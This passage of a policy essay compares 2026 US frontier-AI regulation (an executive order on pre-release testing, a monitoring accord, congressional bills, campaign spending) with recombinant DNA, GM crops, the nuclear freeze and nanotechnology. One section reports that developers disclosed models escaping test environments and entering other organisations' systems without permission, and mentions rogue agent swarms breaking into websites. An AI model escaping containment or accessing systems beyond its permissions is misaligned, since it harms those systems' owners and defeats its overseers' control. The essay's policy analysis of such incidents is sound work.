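Mythos partly inspired a draft executive order, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. It cut the government's review period from the 90 days proposed in the draft to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI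 Models*.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three steps.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
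2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

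Biden's order required companies to report their safety tests, whereas Trump's invites them to hand over the model itself. Officials can learn more from a model than from a company's account of it, but they get the model only if the company agrees. Trump's order also selects models by what they can do, which avoids Newsom's objection to thresholds based on computing power. But this criterion covers only hacking, while Biden's order also covered other dangers, such as biological weapons.

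Secrecy is a bigger weakness. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since there are currently none.

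### The September accord

Over the following months several developers admitted that their models had got out of control during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence.

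On 29 September, two weeks after calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Trump met the heads of the industry and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All but xAI had also made the 2023 promises.

The accord calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts by the models to get into systems they should not touch. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

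None of this is law, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and its text says that legislation may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The executive order Trump signed the same day dealt with terminology, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which presumably explains CAISI's latest name.

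In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force is supposed to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). It has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The 2023 promises had no such deadline. In November, however, the administration had still not said how it would check companies' compliance.

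### The midterms and three bills

Congress did not act before the November elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill, but the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

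Candidates of both parties talked about AI during the campaign, mostly about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses. The newsletter Transformer concluded afterwards that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured safety rules did better than the AI industry's groups.

A month later Transformer published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. That goes further than the general support for regulation that pollsters found in 2023, but neither finding is much use for predicting how people will vote.

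By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would direct a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would verify companies' safety, and there would be no binding federal safety standards.
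- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models against government standards even before a company used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models did to others.

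The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much goes into developing them, and require human oversight of the work. CAISI could in effect forbid a company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim thinks the 18-month delay is the draft's biggest problem, which is hard to dispute given how much changed between April and December 2026.

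None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In September Trahan's bill still contained three years of preemption, which had put off safety advocates and some Democrats. The new version drops preemption. It has no Republican sponsor so far, and Jay Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined it. Any bill would in practice need sixty votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

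### Did 2023 prepare the ground?

The June order is the best evidence that new capabilities would have forced a response anyway. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and his vice president had made a point of not discussing AI safety. Yet within two months of Mythos, his administration was asking companies for early access to their models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

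That description overlooks CAISI, which was already assessing Mythos in April. Largely because of the institute founded in 2023, the government had specialists ready to examine the model and a working relationship with its developer. But when Trump's officials designed a permanent process, they gave it to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. Their order did not mention CAISI and listed NIST's director as only one of several people to consult. If the surviving institute had been shaping policy, it would surely have been given a larger part in the job it was created to do.

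The idea of "trusted partners" also has a more recent source in Anthropic's release of Mythos to organisations that needed to repair their software, which had just shown how the idea could work.

People who had never read the 2023 pause letter could easily have written the accord. The letter's signatories had asked for independent audits, and the companies had promised that year to have outside experts run tests. But the accord's resemblance to those proposals is weak evidence that it came from them, because banks also have internal controls, a separate team that checks them, auditors and a board committee, and Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates Wall Street.

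The influence of 2023 is easier to see in Congress. The SAFE draft would give its most far-reaching powers to CAISI, which already has staff, test methods and contacts in the companies. Aides told Roll Call that the stalled Senate bill builds on one that Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, got through committee in the previous Congress (2023 and 2024). The September version of Trahan's bill would have required developers to publish safety frameworks, as some had been doing voluntarily since 2023. Because the Commerce Department already has a centre for AI safety, it was also easier for Trahan to argue for keeping the work there, "out in the open where the public can see it", and away from the national security agencies.

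But these texts had stalled for months or years. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credits the employees' warnings with reviving several of them. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their own testing bill, they pointed to recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites. So the incidents and warnings probably explain why Congress took an interest, and earlier work gave members something to propose.

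The people from 2023 are harder to assess. Amodei signed the extinction statement that year and the accord in 2026, and the employees who spoke out in September were insiders like those who had driven the first surge. They clearly got politicians' attention, but a background in AI safety could be a handicap with the administration, as it was for Burns.

What remains of the 2023 agenda has so far had legal force mainly in the states. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Trump revoked the order, but by then legislators elsewhere knew the threshold and could write it into law.

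## Would a mass movement have made these efforts last?

Skocpol argued that the cap-and-trade bill failed to pass because its campaigners had too little organisation outside Washington. Her argument is often read as support for a common lesson from failed insider campaigns, that elite support fades and popular support endures. But whether a policy survives once people stop paying attention is a separate question from whether it passes. Two popular campaigns offer some evidence on that question. European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops won binding laws that still apply. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze was at least as popular, but it lost most of its prominence within a few years.

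### GM crops in Europe

The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached European ports in late 1996, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary soybeans. The timing was bad for the companies selling them, because that March the British government had admitted, after years of official reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the soybeans, some French farmers destroyed GM plants, and British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

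A 1990 directive already required companies to get approval before selling a GM crop in the EU. After October 1998 the approvals stopped. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No law imposed this moratorium, which lasted until the European Commission approved a type of GM sweet maize for import in May 2004.

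Meanwhile the EU wrote the stricter rules. Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 law, requires an environmental risk assessment for each GM organism, public consultation and monitoring after release, and limits approvals to ten years at a time. Two regulations in 2003 added tracing and labelling requirements, with an exemption for accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Since 2015 national governments have also been able to ban the growing of GM crops without showing that they are dangerous, and 17 countries soon did. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But the EU still imports large amounts of GM soy to feed animals, and shops don't have to label the meat and milk from those animals.

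The laws on GM food have lasted better than public concern about it. In a 2010 EU survey, about two-thirds of people were concerned about GM ingredients in food. In 2019, a similar survey asked people to pick their main concerns from a list, and just over a quarter picked GM ingredients. The change in the question explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

So by then commercial interests and the approval procedure were protecting the rules, rather than public alarm. Organic farmers and food companies had built a business on being GM-free and would have lost money if the rules had gone. Member states could rarely agree by the required majority to let farmers grow a new GM crop, and the Commission was reluctant to approve one without their support. Officials had created the approval requirement in 1990, before most Europeans had heard of GM food, so the movement's greatest success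 depended on earlier insider policy.

The rules have also been very hard to update. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the 2001 directive covered plants made by newer gene-editing methods, including some that breeders might have produced by conventional means. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states did not agree to exempt many of these plants until December 2025. The NIH had repeatedly rewritten its recombinant DNA rules over a similar length of time. People who think the European rules were too strict from the start will see the rules' durability as a defect.

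### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Town meetings across New England endorsed it, and in June 1982 a crowd usually estimated at about a million people gathered in New York to demand disarmament. That autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Polls regularly found that more than 70 percent of Americans supported it.

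The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it also voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, so members could support both the freeze and a new weapon. The Senate rejected its own version of the resolution in October. President Reagan had meanwhile offered the public other ways to feel safer. He said he wanted to reduce arsenals, not freeze them, and proposed a defence against missiles. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and press coverage of the freeze campaign dwindled.

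The nuclear freeze campaign did have some lasting results. It merged with an older peace group in 1987, and the merged group still exists as Peace Action. Congress limited MX deployment to 50 missiles in 1985, and peace groups, including the merged group, lobbied for the 1992 law that suspended American nuclear tests. The historian Lawrence Wittner also credits the anti-nuclear movement with pushing Reagan towards the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. That is plausible, but Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons, and the treaty would have been very unlikely without Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

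The nuclear freeze campaigners had a harder task than the opponents of GM crops. They needed the president and a hostile foreign government to act, whereas a few European ministers could block GM crops just by withholding approval. The freeze campaign also had no equivalent of the organic farmers, who had a financial stake in the outcome. Almost everyone would benefit from a lower risk of nuclear war, but hardly anyone's income depended on a freeze, and weapons factories gave many congressional districts a reason to oppose one.

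### The argument within AI policy

People working on AI policy have been arguing about this in their own field, mostly using climate change as the example. The research group Social Change Lab concluded in a 2025 report that most AI safety advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Its co-author Cathy Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement gained from having many kinds of group, from local campaigns to activist shareholders, that shared one overall goal. She was unsure whether people worried about extinction, copyright, jobs or data centres could agree on one.

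PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. Felix De Simone of its American branch says that a pause is already popular and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. Turnout so far suggests that this will be hard. When protesters marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Yet an NBC News poll had found that voters' opinion of AI was, on balance, worse than their opinion of ICE, the federal immigration agency.

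Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, attributes the gap to what the protests are about. He thinks hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children or a local data centre, but not over extinction. A 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy therefore wants safety advocates to ally with people who have more immediate complaints. He argues that Congress will eventually pass something, and that the organised groups that show up will decide what is in it.

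The best-known opponent of a mass movement is Leicht, in the 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. His main objection is that a movement has to pick a demand and stick to it, because members treat a change of demand as a betrayal, while good AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement founded in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something impossible. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so a safety movement would have no agreed measure to justify changing course.

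The history of GM crops gives this objection some support, since opponents won lasting rules but Europe then spent years arguing over how those rules applied to gene editing. The nuclear freeze campaign supports it too, because it had a single demand, which Reagan could counter by promising something that sounded better.

Leicht also fears that politicians would discount existing public support if they thought it had been manufactured. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. He attributes this partly to opposition that looked genuine, including from populists on the right, and thinks that opposition would have carried less weight if AI safety funders had organised it. He also expects reasonable organisations to be blamed for a movement's extremists. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive,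 Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but opponents of regulation could still use the connection.

Leicht adds in a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, that once an aspect of AI becomes a major public issue, policy on it will depend more on the economy and the general political mood than on the merits. Some supporters of a movement also worry about polarisation. De Simone, for example, says that a partisan split over AI like the one over climate change must be avoided at all costs. Leicht would keep technical safety rules out of public attention for as long as possible and let experts on both sides reach a compromise.

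The weakness of this advice is that politicians tried it in 2023, and a new president cancelled the main American result on his first day in office. Leicht's answer is that the public already supports regulation without a movement, so advocates should work through narrow groups with real constituencies. He cites Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. His position is close to McCoy's in that both want unions and parents involved. They disagree about whether to join these groups in one coalition, and about whether catastrophic risk would stay on the agenda once its members began bargaining.

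### Campaign money in 2026

The first large test of public politics on AI came through election spending rather than a mass movement. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by AI investors and executives, favours light regulation. It had raised more than $75 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and is tied to three super PACs.

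By late June AI groups had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections. Fortune (2026) attributed $22 million to groups favouring faster development and nearly $28 million to groups favouring safety. After 35 elections, it concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return.

The candidates' results look much better than that, but they are weak evidence of what the money did, because campaign groups like to back people who were going to win anyway. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting a vote. Public First Action had won 10 of its 11 races.

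The exception was New York's 12th congressional district, where both sides spent heavily on the same Democratic primary. Public First backed Alex Bores, a prominent supporter of AI regulation, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the beginning. In *The Flood*, Leicht takes the race as a warning, because a charismatic champion of safety lost even with $19 million spent to elect him. He argues that visible spending by a few groups attracts opposing money, which can cancel it out at a fraction of the cost. He also reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on AI.

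The order of events weakens this as an argument against public campaigning, though. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledged support, when safety protests were still tiny and half a year before Anthropic's gift. The industry was evidently willing to spend against regulation without a mass movement provoking it. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the super PAC still had $31.5 million in its main account. If safety groups had stayed out, politicians might have learned that supporting AI rules was dangerous.

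Most of this was elite politics conducted in public, with executives and investors paying for advertisements about AI that voters watched. Guardrails Alliance, a group formed in June, had a somewhat broader base that included union members as well as AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to act.

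The draft offered much of what safety advocates had wanted since 2023. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours, and hire a licensed outside body to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost $1 million a day. CAISI would finally have a basis in statute, and Congress could give it $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its budget. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them.

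Leading safety groups rejected the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Leicht complains that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and that one ended with a vigil for dead children. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption. People with quite different concerns opposed it too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", and that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter".

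Leicht, who says he liked the draft, thinks ARI and its allies were captive to their coalition. They had joined with unions, child safety groups and populists to defeat the ban on state laws, and most of those partners would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models. He grants that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but he worries that the next politician who considers an unpopular compromise will remember what happened to Trahan.

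The groups' best reply is that refusing worked. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill covered. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, supported the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a press release from Trahan's office. ARI still objected, pointing out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin at once, while the market for outside auditors would take years to develop. It then published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in which federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed.

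The narrower clause was a success for the safety groups, but only on paper. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. Leicht's observation that broad coalitions are better at blocking things than at agreeing on a replacement fits this record well. It also fits the GM moratorium, but European law already required approval there, so blocking gave the campaigners most of what they wanted. When American safety groups block a federal bill, the state laws survive but companies face no new federal duty.

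### Numbers, districts and a continuing stake

The number of supporters seems to matter least in making a policy last. The nuclear freeze campaign had majority support in polls, drew a million people to a rally in New York and won ballot measures, but Congress responded with a nonbinding resolution. A symbolic measure would satisfy general support for AI regulation even more easily.

Organisation in many districts is more useful when a bill is close to a vote, because members of Congress hear from people who can reward or punish them. Health reform had this kind of organisation in 2010, and the climate bill mostly didn't. But the freeze campaign also had active local groups across the country, and they could not keep the issue prominent after 1984. Volunteers get tired, and a campaign built to win a vote has less to do once the vote is over.

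The policies that lasted usually had a smaller group with a continuing reason to defend them, such as Europe's organic farmers or the biosafety staff at American universities. Such a group can still fail, as the companies that lost their clean energy credits in 2025 did. It helps if the defenders also have a procedure to use, like the European approval process or the lawsuit that kept Nixon from closing the anti-poverty agency.

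Unions and parents' groups could defend AI laws on jobs or children, but they have little reason to fight for a rule that models be tested for whether they can help with biological weapons. Outside auditors might fight for one if their income depended on it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have required the largest developers to keep hiring them, so they would notice at once if Congress tried to abolish the requirement. But the companies they inspect would also be paying them, so they might defend the requirement firmly and still be less strict in the audits themselves.

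## Where do the comparisons with AI break down?

In 2015, years before ChatGPT, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published Grace's history of the Asilomar conference. Grace wanted to know whether early work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. She chose six features that seemed to make it so and checked how many of them Asilomar had shared. The danger from AI was new, few leading scientists were worried, the prediction was complicated, the remedies would be useless if the danger never arrived, nobody could safely learn from mistakes, and people were acting fifteen years or more in advance.

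Asilomar shared most of the features on Grace's list, at least roughly. The clearest differences from AI were that eminent biologists led it and that they were dealing with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away. AI has become more like Asilomar in both respects since Grace wrote. Two of the most cited computer scientists alive signed the extinction statement in 2023, and by 2026 officials were dealing with models that could already hack.

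In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting at the same Californian conference centre. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the organisers copied the worst parts of the 1975 model by giving the public no say in the agenda and letting people with a financial interest in AI help write the principles. They also accuse the institute of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. Blue and Hogan cite Paul Berg's 2008 warning that publicly funded scientists must work out regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

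Berg's warning is hard to answer, and many of his fellow organisers had similar doubts. Participants at a reunion in 2000 agreed that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made the original model unsuitable for newer technologies. Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they treat catastrophic risk as a distraction from known harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Anthropic held back Mythos because of what it could do to computer systems in 2026, not in the distant future.

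Some people recommend nanotechnology policy as a model for AI. Andrew Maynard and a colleague argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology went well because its supporters consulted activists, educators and others who knew little about the science, while the White House had talked about AI mainly with chief executives. Maynard helped lead the nanotechnology work, so he is partly judging his own work. The consultation produced partnerships and technical standards, but it reached organised groups more than the general public.

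In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems need scarce resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear controls might be a guide. If AI poses little danger, governments could mostly leave it to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. He thought genetic engineering would be the better precedent if AI is dangerous but easy to build. He also doubted that a pause would work without agreement about the risks, and noted that even many signatories of the 2023 letter had ignored it.

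Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, recommend using several analogies at once, because the ways each one fails can also clarify the choices. Eight features seem to have mattered most to what happened after the earlier alarms.

### Whether the danger was real

Within about three years of the 1974 pause, the evidence on recombinant DNA had become much more reassuring. Grace describes the dangers that Asilomar was meant to avert as "close to non-existent". The evidence on AI, by contrast, has become more worrying. In 2023 officials wanted companies to test for several abilities, including hacking. By September 2026 one company had withheld a model because of its hacking ability, and several had admitted that their models got out of control during testing. Evidence for the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control, is still indirect.

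Nanotechnology falls in between, since the experiments on long carbon nanotubes were worrying but no known health disaster followed. Climate change is the closest match. The EPA formally found in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered the public, and seven months later the Senate gave up on its climate bill. Growing evidence can hold experts' attention without leading to a law.

Because Asilomar ended well, it is also a poor test of whether precautions work. In Grace's example, a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures prevent half of the illness, but if it can destroy civilisation, they only delay the catastrophe by about a month. The scientists at Asilomar never had to find out which kind of risk they faced. If AI is the second kind, a record of modestly successful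 safety rules for harmless bacteria offers little reassurance.

### Money, grants and users

Commercial interest in recombinant DNA began earlier than the story of disinterested scientists suggests. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces it to 1969, when Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed using recombinant genes to mass-produce substances such as human hormones. Berg knew before the 1975 conference that Stanford was seeking a patent. The university defended the patent partly as a way to ensure safe use of the technique. Yi finds little evidence that the patent had this effect, since commercial competition to copy the insulin gene soon led to a breach of the NIH Guidelines. Herbert Boyer's work led to the founding of Genentech in 1976, the year the Guidelines came out.

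Even so, the sums were small when Congress was deciding what to do. The universities' lobbying group had a newsletter and a hired lobbyist. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main campaign group, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, all of it for politics. Ignoring inflation, that is two-fifths of everything Stanford's patent ever earned.

A federal agency projected in 2002 that the nanotechnology market would exceed $1 trillion by 2015, according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*. But the companies involved made products as different as sunscreen, chips and drugs, and had few political interests in common. Cap-and-trade is again the better match for AI, because it threatened large companies that already had a lot to lose. Those companies also disagreed with each other, as AI developers do now. General Electric expected to profit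 from a carbon cap, and Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of safety rules that others in the industry oppose.

In the 1970s the NIH could enforce its rules because it provided most of the money for biological research. No agency has that power over frontier AI, because investors and customers pay for it. Nanotechnology is a closer comparison here, since the EPA could only ask companies to volunteer and most of them didn't. But the NIH's funding does not explain all of the scientists' restraint, because they kept to the 1974 pause although nobody was enforcing it.

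Computer chips might partly replace the NIH's grants as a means of control. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, and the United States already restricts their export. But restricting chips gives a government much less control over a model whose weights anyone can download. For such models, Vermeer's account of encryption is more useful than any of the three usual comparisons. For about two decades, the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. The people it was probably most worried about could still get the software, while American companies lost sales. The weakened versions that companies made for export left security flaws that lasted many years after the restrictions ended.

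The more people use a technology, the more a pause would take away. In 1974 hardly anyone outside a laboratory used recombinant DNA, so pausing the research took nothing away from the public. Many people later bought products containing nanomaterials, usually without knowing it. People use chatbots knowingly and would miss them, as they would electricity, which makes a ban on existing AI systems very hard to imagine. But using chatbots also gives people complaints of their own, which they didn't have with recombinant DNA, and in 2026 candidates campaigned on children's use of chatbots.

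### Who pays for the rules

The Second Thoughts blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* says that replacing the world's energy system would cost many trillions of dollars, and calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial by comparison. This seems right for testing and reporting rules. The Great American AI Act, for example, would have put its main duties on the largest developers, so opponents would struggle to present its cost as a bill for each household, the way Republicans presented the cost of cap-and-trade.

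Concentrating a rule's burden on a few firms is not an advantage, though, because those firms can organise against it. Slowing AI down would also burden investors, customers waiting for better products, and perhaps patients waiting for better medicines. A testing rule is therefore like the NIH Guidelines in who bears the burden, while a long slowdown is more like cap-and-trade.

Climate policy also got help that AI safety may not get. American power plants met the Clean Power Plan's target even though the courts had blocked the plan, mainly because cheap natural gas, and to a lesser extent cheap wind and solar power, replaced much of the country's coal. The post's author doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. This doubt is probably too pessimistic about everyday reliability, since businesses don't want to buy a model that breaks into other people's systems. It is more plausible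 for rare catastrophes, because a customer gains almost nothing from paying to make one slightly less likely.

### Rivalry between states

The Cold War did little to stop cooperation on recombinant DNA. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key participant in developing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Laboratories competed fiercely for discoveries, but governments were not yet treating the research as a race between countries.

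American leaders do talk about AI that way. Vance's speech in Paris was about winning, and Vermeer thinks international competition might be the greatest source of risk from AI. Some of the industry's leaders called for a slowdown in 2026. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Waiting for a secure national lead may not solve it, because countries now rarely keep a technological advantage for long, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026).

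Nuclear physics offers a better warning than any of the three surges. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Europe, urged his colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. Some refused. He then tried to get journals to accept papers but delay printing them, which also proved difficult because nobody could enforce the delay. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, Soviet physicists noticed that an American journal was publishing much less about fission. They took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed their government harder to take fission seriously. If rivals cannot verify a pause, they may think the work is advancing in secret.

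Rivalry is less of an obstacle to testing, because testing need not delay a model by much. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in 2026 the US administration, which wanted to win the AI race, still asked companies for early access to their models.

### Defining the object and keeping up with it

Recombinant DNA was fairly easy to define, because a scientist knew whether an experiment joined DNA from different organisms. Carbon dioxide is even easier, because regulators can measure it in tons, and a ton from a power plant warms the planet as much as a ton from a car. Nanotechnology was much harder to define. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), a Greenpeace campaigner wished that people had worried less about the "ology" and more about which materials were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said.

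Size is easy to measure for both particles and frontier AI models, but it doesn't establish whether either is harmful. The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order at least let a company know before training whether the rules would apply, but it becomes less useful as better training methods get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Trump's order instead covers models according to how well they can hack, which is closer to the danger. But officials can only test that ability once a model exists, so such a rule can't easily govern training.

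AI is also changing much faster than most regulators work. The EU took more than 15 years to act on the British academies' advice about registering nanoparticles. At that speed, a recommendation made at Bletchley would take effect in about 2039. The NIH moved much faster on recombinant DNA research, which was also advancing quickly, because it could revise its rules after a public notice and a committee meeting.

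That success is less encouraging for AI than it looks, however. When the NIH was revising its rules most often, it was mainly loosening them, which most researchers wanted. If AI continues to become more dangerous, regulators will have to keep tightening their rules against the wishes of at least some companies. The history of the NIH Guidelines contains little evidence that a flexible procedure works as well for tightening rules.

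| Feature | Frontier AI by December 2026 | Closest of the three | Poorest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger after the alarm | Has grown | Cap-and-trade | Recombinant DNA |
| Money at stake | Very large, with an organised industry | Cap-and-trade | Recombinant DNA |
| A funder that can enforce rules | None | Nanotechnology | Recombinant DNA |
| Users | Large numbers of the public, knowingly | Cap-and-trade | Recombinant DNA |
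| Who pays | A few developers for testing, many people for a slowdown | Recombinant DNA for testing, cap-and-trade for a slowdown | Depends on the rule |
| Rivalry between states | Strong | None fits well | Recombinant DNA |
| Defining what to regulate | Difficult | Nanotechnology | Cap-and-trade |
| Speed of change | Very fast | Recombinant DNA | Cap-and-trade |

Recombinant DNA is the most popular comparison, but it is the poorest match on five of the eight features. It is probably popular largely because of its story, in which scientists notice a danger, stop work and write sensible rules, and things turn out fine.

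### Preemption and voluntary rules

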